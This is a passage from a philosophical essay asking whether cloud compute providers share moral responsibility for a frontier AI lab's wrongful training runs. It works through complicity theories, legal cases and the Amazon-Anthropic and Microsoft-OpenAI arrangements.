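Bazargan-Forward examines intervening agency by comparing two murders. In *Uncertain Murder 1*, the narrator wants an innocent enemy dead and asks a friend to kill him, thinking there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it. In *Uncertain Murder 2*, he builds a machine to kill the enemy, and the machine works 60% of the time. The enemy dies in both cases. Bazargan-Forward thinks the narrator is liable on exactly the same basis in each, because both times he culpably acted in a way that caused the death, whether through a friend or a machine.

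He says the same of a woman who gives a robber a gun in return for a quarter of the loot. She is liable for the armed robbery because she culpably risked causing it, and the robber's free choice doesn't change the basis of her liability. A lab's free choice would not change the basis of a provider's liability either.

The narrator wants someone dead in both murder cases, which makes the point easy to accept. A cloud company normally wants to be paid, so a fairer pair of cases would remove the murderous intention. In such a pair, one provider rents machines to a lab, knowing there is a 5% chance that the lab's managers will continue a training run after its containment fails. The other provider does its own training, using control software that has a 5% chance of continuing after the same failure. The public faces the same danger from both, and if Bazargan-Forward is right, their liability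 has the same basis.

However, the lab's managers, unlike software, have a duty to stop. People are normally entitled to rely on others to do what they ought to do. A driver with a green light needn't slow down at every junction in case someone runs the red, though she knows that some drivers do. A provider could claim a similar right to assume that its customers will behave properly. Bazargan-Forward might answer that the 5% already takes account of the managers' consciences, but the driver's right doesn't depend on a prediction about what other drivers will do. It comes from a division of labour about who has to take which precautions, in which software can't take part.

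This seems to be the best part of the provider's original reply. On this view, the lab's agency matters morally even though the causal link remains. But the view has limits, just as a driver who sees another car speeding towards the red light has to brake. How far a provider may rely on a lab depends on what the provider knows about it.

### Help that may have made no difference

The next difficulty is that help is often unnecessary. Gardner imagines lending tools to a burglar who would have got into the house without them. He thinks the lender is still complicit if the tools did help the burglar.

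The best-known legal example is the Supreme Court of Alabama's *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge* (*State v. Tally*). According to Quimbee's *State v. Tally*, a summary for law students, a man named Ross had seduced a sister of the Skeltons, Judge John Tally's in-laws. When Ross fled towards the town of Stevenson, the Skeltons rode after him, heavily armed. Tally learned that someone was sending Ross a telegram to warn him, and told the telegraph operator not to deliver it. The Skeltons caught Ross and shot him dead.

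Nobody could prove that the telegram would have saved Ross. The judges were hearing an impeachment rather than a murder trial, but they had to decide whether Tally was an accomplice to murder, and in 1894 they decided that he was. They held it was enough that his help had made the killing easier and deprived Ross of "a single chance of life".

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher who thinks complicity needs no causal link, reads the case as support for his view, because the Skeltons were already determined and well armed, so Tally's help looks redundant. Kaiserman replies that it wasn't redundant if it closed off a possible escape. While Ross had a chance of being warned, the Skeltons' efforts were not sufficient for his death, and Tally's message helped make them sufficient.

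*Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses *Broughton*, a recent English case that contrasts with *Tally*. A man brought his girlfriend drugs at a festival, at her request, and then failed for hours to get her effective help when she became dangerously ill. An expert put her chance of surviving with prompt treatment at about 90%, but the Court of Appeal overturned the man's manslaughter conviction because it remained realistically possible that she would have died anyway. The prosecution had to prove that his failure caused her death, whereas in *Tally* it only had to prove that the judge had aided the killers. The two courts applied different law, more than a century apart, so the comparison shouldn't carry too much weight, but it fits the view that contributing to a death is easier to establish than causing one.

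When a lab could train its model without a provider's chips, the chips are most likely to help by speeding up training. Suppose a lab already has the fifty thousand chips it needs, and a second provider adds another fifty thousand. If training speeds up in proportion, the run takes about five weeks instead of ten. The lab could have trained the model without the second provider, but it would have finished five weeks later. If the lab's wrong was building the model too quickly, the second provider contributed to that wrong.

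The lost weeks would also matter under the reasoning in *Tally*, because a tester might have found a flaw in that time or a court might have halted the run. A critic could not prove that either would have happened, but the Alabama judges didn't require such proof. If the lab used the saved time for testing, the provider can fairly answer that its chips made the model safer.

### The lab's later choices

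After signing a supply contract, the lab still decides what to train, whether to continue when something goes wrong, when to release the model and how to respond to complaints. Many people would say that the provider's connection to a harm grows weaker with each decision. Neither Hart and Honoré's principle nor Gardner's explains why. On a strict reading of Hart and Honoré's, the first free decision breaks the causal chain, so the later ones make no further difference. On Gardner's, the provider's contribution continues through every decision.

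Bazargan-Forward suggests that probability may explain it. If an act is more wrong the likelier it is to lead to a wrong, someone at the start of a long chain acts less wrongly than someone at the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider signs a contract when there is a 90% chance that the lab will use the machines for a frontier model, a 20% chance that such a model will be dangerous, and a 25% chance that the lab will release it even so. The chance of a dangerous release is then:

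0.90 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.045, or 4.5%

An executive who approves the release of a model she knows is dangerous does not have this uncertainty. But the provider's figure would be the same if every later step were an accident rather than a choice.

Kadish doubts that probability explains our reactions. In his example, a father lends his car to a daredevil son who has never learned to drive, and the son kills someone. Most people think the father deserves less punishment than the son. Kadish compares the father with a man who drives over a mountain road in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes, skids and kills a hitchhiker. The accident required a sudden rainstorm, a drop in temperature and a hitchhiker in the wrong place, yet nobody blames the driver less because it was so unlikely. Kadish infers that we make a special allowance for human choices, however likely those choices are.

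The example may prove less than he thinks, because ice on a mountain road in winter is unsurprising. If the man had taken the same car across a desert in July and skidded in a freak ice storm, he would seem less reckless. The deciding factor may be how far someone should have expected the later events, whether or not they were choices.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's rule that the more predictable a person's behaviour is, the less it breaks the causal connection, even if the behaviour is voluntary. A lab that rents a gigawatt of AI chips and then trains a frontier model has done what both sides expected when they signed the contract, so its decision hardly weakens the provider's link to the model. A decision to ignore a failed safety test would weaken that link more, unless the lab had a history of ignoring such failures. On this view, one very surprising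 decision could weaken the provider's link to the harm more than ten routine ones.

Feinberg also considered how strongly the first person pushed the second to act. In *Wallace*, a woman attacked a former partner with acid and left him in constant pain. He later asked for euthanasia in Belgium, and his doctors agreed. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that she caused his death, even though he and his doctors decided carefully, because only the ruin of his life could have led him to choose death. The jury, however, convicted her of a lesser offence than murder. A cloud provider gives a lab no comparable push. The lab wanted to train models before it looked for chips, so its decision to train is its own in a way that the victim's decision to die was not. This is a good reason to say the provider contributes to what the lab does rather than causing it.

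In all these examples, one person finishes acting before the next person chooses. A compute provider, however, keeps supplying machines after the lab has chosen. In the sixth week of a ten-week run, the lab has already decided to start, so that decision can't come between the sixth week's supply and the result. Keeping a large data centre running takes continuous work, so the provider is doing more than failing to switch the machines off. Even if it weren't, Gardner thinks that failing to prevent something can also be a causal contribution.

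Intervening agency is therefore a poor defence for a cloud provider when the lab commits the wrong during training. It is a better defence if the lab moves the finished model to another company's cloud and recklessly releases it from there, because the lab makes that decision after the first provider's part is over.

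## Does it matter that the computing power is indispensable?

No lab can train a frontier model without an enormous amount of computing power. It is tempting to infer that the companies that rent it out deserve more blame for a wrongful training run than, say, the firm that cleans the lab's offices. But "indispensable" can mean three different things here:

1. The lab can't train the model without computing power of this kind.
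2. The lab can't train the model without one particular provider.
3. The lab can't train the model if all the providers refuse.

Computing power is indispensable to frontier AI labs for now, since no lab has found a way to avoid the arithmetic that training requires. That doesn't make any one provider indispensable, just as a driver who needs petrol doesn't need a particular petrol station. Nor, strictly, does it make the providers indispensable as a group, because a lab could own its machines, as Google and SpaceX do.

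The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, told the US Federal Trade Commission that, besides the cost of building its own machines, a start-up would face bottlenecks in the supply of components and need specialists whose knowledge of scarce hardware is largely unwritten. That was some years ago, and the leading labs have since raised far more money. They could probably stop depending on the cloud companies eventually, but not in time for their next model.

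### How much a run depends on one provider

Lepora and Goodin call a contribution *definitely essential* if every possible way of committing the wrong requires it, and *potentially essential* if only some ways do. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, gives the example of someone who smuggles a sniper rifle past security to an assassin. The smuggler's contribution is definitely essential only if the assassin had no realistic alternative. Far-fetched alternatives don't count, so a cloud provider couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the lab might have founded a chip company ten years earlier.

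Between these categories there are degrees, which Lepora and Goodin measure by what they call centrality. List the ways in which the wrong might happen, give each a probability, and pick out the ways that require the contribution. Then:

centrality = total probability of the ways that require the contribution ÷ total probability of all the ways

Suppose a lab needs any two of three providers, A, B and C, for a training run that would be morally wrong. It would use A and B with probability 0.5, A and C with probability 0.3, and B and C with probability 0.2.

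| Providers used | Probability | Counts towards A | Counts towards B | Counts towards C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Centrality | | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The three scores sum to 2 because every way of doing the run requires two providers and counts once for each, so the scores are not shares of the blame or of anything else. A sole provider would score 1. In general, if a lab needs exactly *k* of its *n* possible providers, the scores sum to *k* and average *k/n*.

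A's score of 0.8 doesn't mean that A could stop the run 80% of the time. If A alone refuses, the lab uses B and C. No single refusal stops the run, while refusals by any two providers do. So A's refusal makes the difference only if exactly one of the others refuses as well. If B and C each refuse independently with probability *q*, the chance of that is:

2*q*(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 10%, this comes to 18% for all three providers, even though their centrality ranges from 0.5 to 0.8. Centrality reflects how heavily the lab's likely plans rely on a provider, which is different from what the provider could prevent.

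The score also falls if the lab hires spare capacity. Suppose the lab hires all three providers but still needs only two, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing to deliver. A's machines are necessary only if exactly one of the others fails. There is about a 9% chance that A delivers and this happens, and about a 99% chance that the run goes ahead, so A's centrality drops to about 0.09. B's and C's scores drop to the same level, even though all three companies supply the run.

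Lepora and Goodin would still hold these suppliers responsible to some degree. They discuss a firing squad whose four bullets strike the prisoner's heart at the same moment. The prisoner would have died without any one of the shots, but each marksman was potentially essential, because the other guns might have jammed. Still, 0.09 seems much too low for a company whose machines do a third of the work. Lepora and Goodin say that centrality also depends on the size of a contribution, but their ratio doesn't include size.

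Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a blog post prompted by debates about civilians in war, treats this kind of problem as a reason to deny that causation comes in degrees. It argues that if causal contributions came in degrees, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them. The example of A, B and C supports that premise, since centrality ranks the providers but the chance of stopping the run doesn't. But the conclusion seems too strong. We can measure a city's size by area or population, and the two may rank cities differently, but some cities are still bigger than others. A more cautious conclusion is that nobody should read much into the difference between 0.7 and 0.8.

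### From one cloud to many

In July 2019 OpenAI announced what it called an exclusive computing partnership with Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive claim to OpenAI's new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, and OpenAI later signed the large contracts with Oracle and Amazon.

While the exclusive arrangement lasted, Microsoft's centrality for any particular OpenAI run was close to 1. But a contract's exclusivity doesn't prove that the supplier is necessary, and Google and Amazon had big data centres too. If Microsoft had refused to host a run, it would have been under pressure to let OpenAI go elsewhere, and the move would probably have taken months. Microsoft was therefore close to indispensable for training a given model by a given date, but much less so for training a similar model eventually. Which of these matters depends on what the wrong was. A delay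 of several months would have removed much of the wrong if it was haste, but would only have postponed it if it was creating a dangerous model at all.

Anthropic has contracts with at least six suppliers. Each is less essential to Anthropic than Microsoft was to OpenAI only if Anthropic has capacity to spare. If a lab needs all six of its suppliers, each has a score of 1, the same as a sole supplier. If it could manage with any five, the average would be about 0.83.

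Anthropic seems to have little spare computing capacity, since it spent billions on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. But some of its machines serve customers, and a lab that lost a supplier could move those machines to an important training run. The number of suppliers alone is therefore poor evidence of how essential each one is. An outsider would also have to know how much capacity the lab could spare and how many customers it would be willing to disappoint to finish the run.

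### Refusing together

Any two of A, B and C could stop the run by refusing, but each can truthfully say that refusing alone would achieve nothing. *Overdetermined Atrocities* (Stewart 2012) discusses the same excuse in a firing squad of eight, where each soldier can tell himself that the prisoner would have died anyway. If people are responsible only for harm that depends on them individually, nobody is responsible for the death. Stewart regards this as a central moral problem of our time, not as proof that the soldiers are innocent.

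Unlike the members of a firing squad, who follow one officer's order, cloud companies make separate decisions. But Stewart also considers looser groups. He describes the companies that did business in apartheid South Africa as a random and surprisingly large collection. Far fewer arms dealers could have supplied Angola's civil war. Hyperscalers are closer to the arms dealers in this respect, since there are few enough of them to watch one another.

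The companies could refuse together, although competition law may forbid rivals to agree on a boycott. A loose set of companies also has no way of making a decision, so it is odd to blame the set for failing to make one. But their joint power can still change each company's position. If C refuses, the lab needs both A and B for the run, so each now scores 1. C's refusal doesn't stop the run by itself, but it makes A and B irreplaceable, and neither can still say that its own refusal would be pointless.

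### Power to prevent, and the trouble with electricity

Indispensable contributors might be more to blame because they have the power to prevent the wrong. The International Criminal Court relied on this idea in 2012, when it convicted the Congolese warlord Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using child soldiers. According to Stewart, the majority held that only those with essential tasks have the "power to frustrate the commission of the crime by not performing their tasks", and therefore treated Lubanga as a joint perpetrator rather than an accomplice. His lawyer had argued that the soldiers who made him leader didn't need him, and one judge disputed that the law required an essential contribution.

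The court's test applies to people who carry out a common plan, so it wouldn't make a sole cloud provider a co-principal in whatever its customer does. But part of the reasoning is still relevant. If Microsoft alone could have stopped a dangerous run, it had a reason to consider stopping it that an easily replaced supplier would not have had.

But the power to stop a run can't explain all of the extra blame, because electricity is indispensable too. If only one utility can serve the site, its centrality is 1, but few people would blame that utility as much as a company that built and runs the data centre for the lab.

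Experiments also suggest that ordinary people's judgments of an accomplice's responsibility depend little on whether the help was strictly necessary. *Sobre la distinción entre complicidad necesaria y no necesaria en el derecho* (Rusca, 2025) describes studies that Paul Robinson and John Darley ran at Rutgers University in 1990 and 1991. Participants read about a woman who murders her husband with a friend's help, and rated the friend's responsibility on a scale from 0 (no punishment) to 10 (life in prison).

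| What the friend did | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Told her where to buy a gun | 6.15 |
| Gave her a gun after she had failed to get one, and showed her how to use it | 9.18 |
| Warned her, just in time, that her husband was about to leave town | 9.21 |

Robinson and Darley classed the warning as necessary help and the gun as only substantial help, but the two received almost identical ratings. This evidence is limited because both ratings are near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference, and because the friend knew exactly which murder he was helping with. Still, the ratings rise sharply when the friend supplies something the killer couldn't get for herself. This suggests that scarcity distinguishes computing power from air.

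### Scarce goods

Spanish courts have had to decide when help is indispensable, because the sentence depends on it. Article 28(b) of the Penal Code covers people who cooperate in a crime "with an act without which it would not have been carried out". These people, known as necessary cooperators, face the same penalty as the perpetrator, while other accomplices face a lighter one. Stewart's *Complicity* (2014), a comparative survey, mentions other countries that have largely given up the distinction between perpetrators and accomplices but still separate necessary assistance from assistance "readily available elsewhere".

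In 1966, the Spanish scholar Enrique Gimbernat Ordeig identified two readings of the rule and rejected both, for reasons he restates in *A vueltas con la imputación objetiva, la participación delictiva, la omisión impropia* (2013). On the first, a judge asks whether the crime would have happened at all without the help. No judge can know that, and since courts must give defendants the benefit of the doubt, nobody would ever count as a necessary cooperator. On the second, any help that causally affected the crime is necessary, so the category covers nearly everyone. Rusca makes a similar complaint about Argentine courts that ask whether, without the help, the crime would have happened exactly as it did. Someone who merely drives a robber to the scene would count as a necessary cooperator under that test, because otherwise the robber would have arrived some other way.

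Gimbernat Ordeig proposed asking instead whether the accomplice supplied a scarce good, meaning something the perpetrator lacked and would have found hard to get. Pistols, dynamite and poison are scarce, while knives, hammers and ladders are abundant. Scarcity is judged at the moment of the act, and a pistol still counts as scarce even if the perpetrator might have found another by luck or hard work. Gimbernat Ordeig defended the test partly on grounds of fairness, because an accomplice can't know whether his help is strictly necessary but does know whether he is solving a serious problem for the perpetrator.

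Rusca's test for scarcity has two stages. A court first asks whether an average person in the perpetrator's society would find the thing hard to obtain, and then whether the perpetrator would. A pistol is not scarce for someone in a neighbourhood where anyone can easily get a gun. Scarcity matters, on Rusca's account, because whoever supplies a scarce thing has probably removed a serious obstacle to the crime.

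The test fits computing power well. Anyone with a credit card can rent a few chips for an afternoon, so a provider that did no more than that would be a minor accomplice. But a gigawatt of linked AI chips is hard to get even for a rich lab. A, B and C would all count as suppliers of a scarce good, although none of them is indispensable on its own, and they still would if the lab hired a spare. The test also explains why air is different. Electricity is a mixed case, because power for an office is abundant but a gigawatt connection is not. A utility that built a power station for one lab would therefore be much like the provider. If the utility knew nothing about the lab's plans, that seems to me only partly right, but the same would be true of a provider that knew nothing.

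Scarcity alone isn't enough, however. Rusca borrows the example of an accomplice who supplies a silencer to a killer planning to shoot his victim in a deserted place. Silencers may be hard to get, but this one removes no serious obstacle. Likewise, a provider might supply rare chips to a lab that already had all it needed for the run.

Gimbernat Ordeig admits that although Spanish courts welcomed his test, it did little to help them distinguish the two kinds of accomplice, and he blames his own failure to define scarcity well. In 2013 he renamed it the theory of non-neutral acts, which he presents as a more precise version of the same idea. Under this theory, someone who knows of the crime is an ordinary accomplice if he contributes an everyday act, such as selling a kitchen knife or driving a passenger, and a necessary cooperator if his act falls outside everyday life.

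The 1966 and 2013 versions of the test give the same result for pistols and dynamite. They give different results for computing power, which is scarce but which cloud companies rent out every day. A provider that knew of the lab's wrong would be a necessary cooperator under the 1966 version and probably an ordinary accomplice under the 2013 version. The results may differ because things can be scarce for different reasons. Pistols are hard to get in Spain largely because the law restricts them, so someone who hands one to a murderer also helps him get around a safeguard. AI chips are hard to get mainly because factories can't make enough of them. A provider that rents them out removes an obstacle, but usually not one meant to protect the public.

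Even on the later version, an everyday act can amount to complicity. In one Spanish Supreme Court case, kidnappers kept a man in a tiny hideout for almost a year. A woman who knew about it washed his clothes and provided the car in which the kidnappers released him. The majority found no complicity in such ordinary acts, but Gimbernat Ordeig sides with the dissenting judges. Muñoz García (2026), in *Tratamiento dogmático de las «conductas neutrales» en la teoría de la intervención*, would draw the line by asking whether a contribution can only be understood as part of the joint crime. Renting general-purpose chips to a lab would rarely meet that test.

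Scarcity probably best explains why indispensable help can deserve more blame, as long as the scarce thing removes a real obstacle. It makes a cloud provider's role more serious than a cleaning firm's, but not as serious as a dynamite supplier's.

### The other dealer

The arms trafficker Viktor Bout, who according to UN experts sold weapons to both sides in Angola, later said, "If I didn't do it, someone else would." Stewart thinks this is hard to contradict, given the world market in weapons. A cloud company could say the same about supplying a lab that has several suppliers.

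The reply shows only that the provider's help was unnecessary, and Gardner and Kaiserman both hold that unnecessary help can still be a contribution. In *The Contribution of Complicity*, Dyson (2022) similarly argues that English law should require an accomplice's assistance to be significant, but not that the crime would have failed without it.

The factual premise may also be false. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, considers a seller whose evidence suggests that nobody else is offering the same weapons in the same quantity or at the same price. If someone else turns out to have been offering them, the sale made no difference, but the seller had no right to count on that. Christensen also points out that an extra seller can push prices down, letting a violent regime afford more weapons.

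Both points are stronger when computing power is scarce. Suppose A supplies 400 of the 1,000 megawatts in a ten-week run, and the other providers have only 250 megawatts free. If A refuses, the others can bring the lab's total to only 850 megawatts. If training slows in proportion, the run takes nearly 12 weeks, and the lab may also pay more for it. A would therefore be wrong to say that refusing would make no difference. If the others had 400 megawatts free at the same price, A would be right, but by taking part it would still supply two-fifths of the power for the run.

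## Must a provider share the lab's aims to be complicit?

A company that supplied two-fifths of the computing power for a wrongful training run can hardly deny that it contributed. But it can say that it didn't share the lab's aims, because it rented out machines for money and would have been equally willing for the lab to use them to forecast the weather. Several philosophers think that a helper's intentions make her complicit, and some think so even when her help had no effect. Their accounts were mostly written with soldiers, gangs and employees in mind, and have to be extended to cover cloud companies.

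### Doing one's part

The best-known account of this kind is in Kutz's *Complicity* (2000). In his example, two friends plan a picnic, and one buys the cheese while the other buys the wine. Although each is the sole author of one purchase, both are authors of the picnic, because each shopped in order to have it. Kutz says that each has a participatory intention, "an intention to do my part of a collective act". A person's part is the task she ought to perform if the group is to reach its shared goal.

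Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Lawson (2011) quotes and then revises in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, holds that people are accountable for the wrongs others do when they intentionally participate in them. This accountability covers everything the group does together, however little difference each person made. Kutz's example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many crews took part that no single airman's bombs were necessary or sufficient to destroy the city, but each airman intended to do his part in the raid. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, explains that this intentional participation calls for regret, memory and self-scrutiny, which nobody would ask of someone who was at home in Iowa.

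People can have a participatory intention without coordinating closely or wanting the goal for its own sake. Kutz wanted his account to cover people who say they are only doing their jobs, and members of crime syndicates that deliberately limit what each member knows.

*Causeless complicity* (Kutz 2007) argues that an accomplice need not make a causal difference to the crime. Kutz discusses Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. By his own account, Larkin went to keep watch outside the store without telling them, and ran when somebody else shouted that the police were coming. He had arrived after the burglary was over, so the appeal court treated him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz argues that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice, even though his silent presence would not have affected the burglary. The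 same goes for someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools in case the first set breaks.

Kutz would test whether help made a causal contribution by asking whether the crime would have happened without it. In these cases it would have, so he requires only that the help was of a kind that could have contributed. He thinks the law has a general rule against helping criminals because such help tends to make crimes more likely, but that doesn't mean each helper's act must have had an effect.

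Suppose a provider reserves 10,000 chips in a standby data centre so that a dangerous run can continue if another supplier's building loses power, and the power never fails. On Kaiserman's test, which counts only help that wasn't redundant, the reserved chips contributed nothing to the model. On Kutz's account, the provider is still complicit if it reserved them in order to do its part in the run.

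### Intentions without effects

Critics find this hard to accept. Lawson cites the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who doubts that anyone can be blamed for an event just for willing it. Lawson also concedes that if no bomber had causally contributed, the disaster at Dresden would not have happened. That shows only that somebody must cause the harm, which Kutz doesn't deny.

A more troubling possibility is that the standby provider seems blameworthy because of effects that the example leaves unstated. The lab may have gone ahead more boldly because it had a reserve, and at the time the reserve made the run more likely to finish. If everyone had known from the start that the reserved chips were broken beyond repair, few people would blame the provider for the model, even if it still thought of itself as part of the project. Kutz can agree, because broken chips could not have contributed. The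 remaining disagreement is about help that would have worked if needed.

Lawson defends Kutz in three ways. First, he takes Kutz's example of a company that sells land mines and imagines a shipping clerk who works twelve-hour shifts while the vice-president for sales only comes in now and then. The company needs them both, and the clerk may contribute more causally, but the vice-president is more to blame. Second, Lawson argues that success is only evidence of how committed someone was. Finally, he compares a lone would-be murderer who fails with someone who tries her best to join in a genocide but kills nobody. Other people carry out the second person's intention, so her failure excuses her less.

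The land-mine example shows that blame isn't proportional to the size of a contribution. It doesn't show that a person who contributes nothing is complicit, because the clerk and the vice-president both contribute something. Only the comparison with genocide supports that conclusion, and it won't convince someone who thinks the failed killer is guilty of an attempt rather than of the deaths. For compute providers, the dispute affects only idle or surplus capacity, because everyone would agree that a provider contributes when its machines are running and the lab needs them.

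### Knowing without intending

Lawson thinks Kutz's principle is still too narrow. Motorists contribute to climate change, but none of them intends to take part in changing the climate, so the principle doesn't apply to them. Lawson would hold people accountable if they *knowingly* contribute to a harm that results from everyone's combined contributions. He sees some merit in including people who ought to have known, but he doesn't include them.

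This change makes it much easier for a cloud company to be complicit. A provider that cares only about the rent can deny that it intends to do its part in building a model, but it can't deny that it knowingly helps. The chip factory, the power company and, in some cases, the lab's paying customers also knowingly help. Lawson answers the worry that this makes too many parties complicit by arguing that responsibility comes in degrees, depending on how far a role commits someone to treating the harmful outcome as her own goal. The vice-president for sales has to promote the mines, perhaps by stressing how destructive they are. An engineer has to make them work, and the clerk only has to make sure the packages arrive. The clerk's share of blame is so small that needing to support a family would probably justify his work.

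On Lawson's view, blame depends first on the kind of role a contributor plays, and the size of the contribution matters only when comparing contributors in the same kind of role. A small company that tuned its chips to one lab's training runs could therefore be more to blame than a large one that rented ten times as many standard chips to the lab. A measure based on how badly the lab needed each supplier might well reverse that ranking.

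### Acting at another's behest

Bazargan-Forward treats most complicity as ordinary causation, but he thinks some cases need a different explanation. In *Assassination Fund*, a villain asks other criminals for money to hire a hitman to kill a troublesome politician. She receives hundreds of small donations, far more than she needs. No single donation is necessary or sufficient for the killing, and one donor's money may have gone unused. Bazargan-Forward still thinks this donor is liable for murder.

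He explains that the villain promised to arrange the killing if she received enough money, and each donor accepted the promise by paying. She then owed it to the donors to go ahead, and only they could release her from the promise. She was therefore acting at their behest, and they are responsible for what she foreseeably does in pursuit of the goal.

A second example, *Yard Cleaning*, is meant to show that this relationship can exist without causation. A disabled man asks somebody to clean his front yard, and she agrees. Later she drives past a messy yard, doesn't realise that it is his, and cleans it because she can't stand the sight of it. While cleaning, she recklessly damages the neighbours' orchids. The man's request didn't lead her to clean the yard that day, but Bazargan-Forward thinks he must still compensate the neighbours, because she had agreed to act for him.

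On this account, whether a compute provider is complicit depends on who acts for whom. In an ordinary rental, the lab asks for machines and the provider promises to run them, so the provider acts at the lab's request. The account might therefore make the lab responsible if the provider carelessly polluted a river while cooling the machines, but it would not make the provider responsible for the lab's model.

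An investment can reverse the relationship, because the lab takes the money on the understanding that it will build and sell models. Amazon made up to $20 billion of its latest investment in Anthropic conditional on commercial milestones. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment to run its models on Amazon's Trainium chips for the next decade. That commitment is a promise by the lab to the provider, much like the villain's promise to her donors, but with a lawful purpose.

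Bazargan-Forward thinks that such a relationship can be stronger or weaker, depending on factors such as how the two sides describe it, how much is at stake and how formal their agreement is. A written contract about frontier AI is formal, and the stakes are high. But neither company describes Anthropic as acting on Amazon's behalf, which weakens the relationship. The account may also implicate too many people, since even Anthropic's smallest investors gave it money on the understanding that it would build models. Bazargan-Forward could reply that their relationship with the company is extremely weak, but he gives no way to tell how weak a relationship must be before it stops mattering.

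### What acting together takes

Promising is only one way for two parties to be connected. Philosophers of action have tried to say more generally what distinguishes doing something together from doing it side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example of John Searle's, in which people scattered around a park all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing in the park might make exactly the same movements, but only the dancers are acting together. The most influential account of the difference is Michael Bratman's. Its main conditions, for two people, are roughly these:

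1. Each intends that the two of them do the thing, and not merely that he does his own bit.
2. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together. If one is set on painting the house green all over and the other on painting it purple, they don't share an intention to paint it.
3. Each responds to the other's intentions and plans, adjusts his own to suit them, and is ready to some extent to help.

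Bratman also requires that all of this be common knowledge between them. But they needn't have the same motive. Rival political parties can pass a law together even if each rejects the other's reasons for supporting it, so a provider that wants profit could share a project with a lab that wants to cure diseases.

Complicity doesn't require a shared intention. Bazargan-Forward imagines a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees a robbery under way and distracts the police without the robbers knowing. She shares no intention with them, but the law would treat her as an accomplice. Blomberg and Hindriks (2020), in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, make a similar point with two robbers who have never spoken. One wants the money behind the counter and the other wants the customers' jewellery. Each needs the other to strike at the same moment, and each realises that the other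 has noticed this. Each is responsible for both thefts, although neither intends that they rob the bank together.

Blomberg and Hindriks argue that the robbers would normally deserve more blame if they had agreed to do it together, because each would then intend the other's criminal intention to succeed as well as his own, which shows a worse will. They admit that some people who heard the two stories saw no difference in blame. Still, their argument supports the sensible view that shared intention makes complicity worse but doesn't determine whether it exists.

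### Renting, designing and owning

A provider that only rents out capacity barely meets Bratman's conditions. Its plans must fit the lab's to some extent, because the chips and electricity have to be ready on the agreed dates. But it need not intend that the two companies build a model. If the lab left the machines idle and kept paying, the provider would not have failed at anything it was trying to do. The two companies may run a data centre together, but that joint activity does not include training the model. Kutz's conditions are less demanding than Bratman's. Blomberg and Hindriks quote him as allowing that people can do something jointly while only knowing that they are likely to contribute to it. On that reading, even a provider that only rents out capacity might count as a participant.

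Joint design comes much closer to acting together. Amazon says Anthropic works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, on future Trainium chips. Anthropic shares what it learns from training Claude, and the two engineering teams talk almost daily about everything from small optimisations to the architecture of the next generation. Both companies also say they worked together to launch Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips on which Anthropic trains and runs its models. If these descriptions are accurate, each company changes its plans in response to the other's, and both intend to produce machines that train Claude well.

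However, the companies wrote these descriptions to advertise their partnership, and other accounts make it sound more like ordinary supply. Fortune (2025) described Project Rainier as a supercomputer designed by Annapurna Labs. Amazon has presented the cluster as part of EC2, its service that lets anyone rent its computers. Over 100,000 customers use Trainium chips, so improvements made with Anthropic also serve customers who have nothing to do with frontier models. Above all, designing a chip together is different from training a model together, and nothing in these announcements suggests that Amazon helps choose the training data, decides how long to test a model or has a say in when to release it.

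A cloud company that owns shares in a lab, or takes a cut of its revenue, wants the lab's plans to succeed, but it doesn't necessarily plan anything with the lab. Ownership is therefore only limited evidence of a shared project. Amazon and Google, for example, hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, which give them little formal say over the details of its plans. But a stake does weaken a provider's claim to be indifferent, because a shareholder loses money if the model fails. It also gives the provider a reason to help beyond what its contract requires. A provider that both owns part of a lab and designs chips with it therefore comes closest to sharing the lab's aims.

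### Sharing the project and sharing the wrong

Even such a provider can say that it intended to help build a model, not to help build one recklessly. Any account based on intention faces this problem, because people can do something intentionally under one description and not under another. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer intends to do his part in producing whatever the company sells, but he needn't intend to sell mines for use in wars, and he will naturally prefer the first description.

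Kutz doesn't let people describe their work in whatever way suits them. In another of his examples, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on a technology with likely military uses. The US Defense Department funds the research, but she says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes no sense unless her aims include those of the whole project, and that she couldn't keep believing her own story. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, objects that some people are so good at deceiving themselves that they would easily keep believing it. She would ask instead whether the story is coherent, given the rules and aims that define the person's job. A basketball player can commit a foul, but he can't reject the rules of basketball and still be a player.

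Her test gives different results for different jobs at a cloud company. A technician who replaces failed power supplies can coherently say that he keeps computers running, whoever uses them. An engineer who tunes a chip to one frontier lab's training runs has to mention frontier models to explain her job, but she doesn't have to mention recklessness, because her chip would be just as useful to a lab that tested its models for an extra six months.

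Whether a provider that shares the lab's project also shares in the wrong therefore depends on what the wrong is. If it is wrong to build such a capable model at all, a provider that joins the project intends the wrongful act, even if it doesn't believe the act is wrong, just as a burglar who sees nothing wrong with burglary still intends to commit it.

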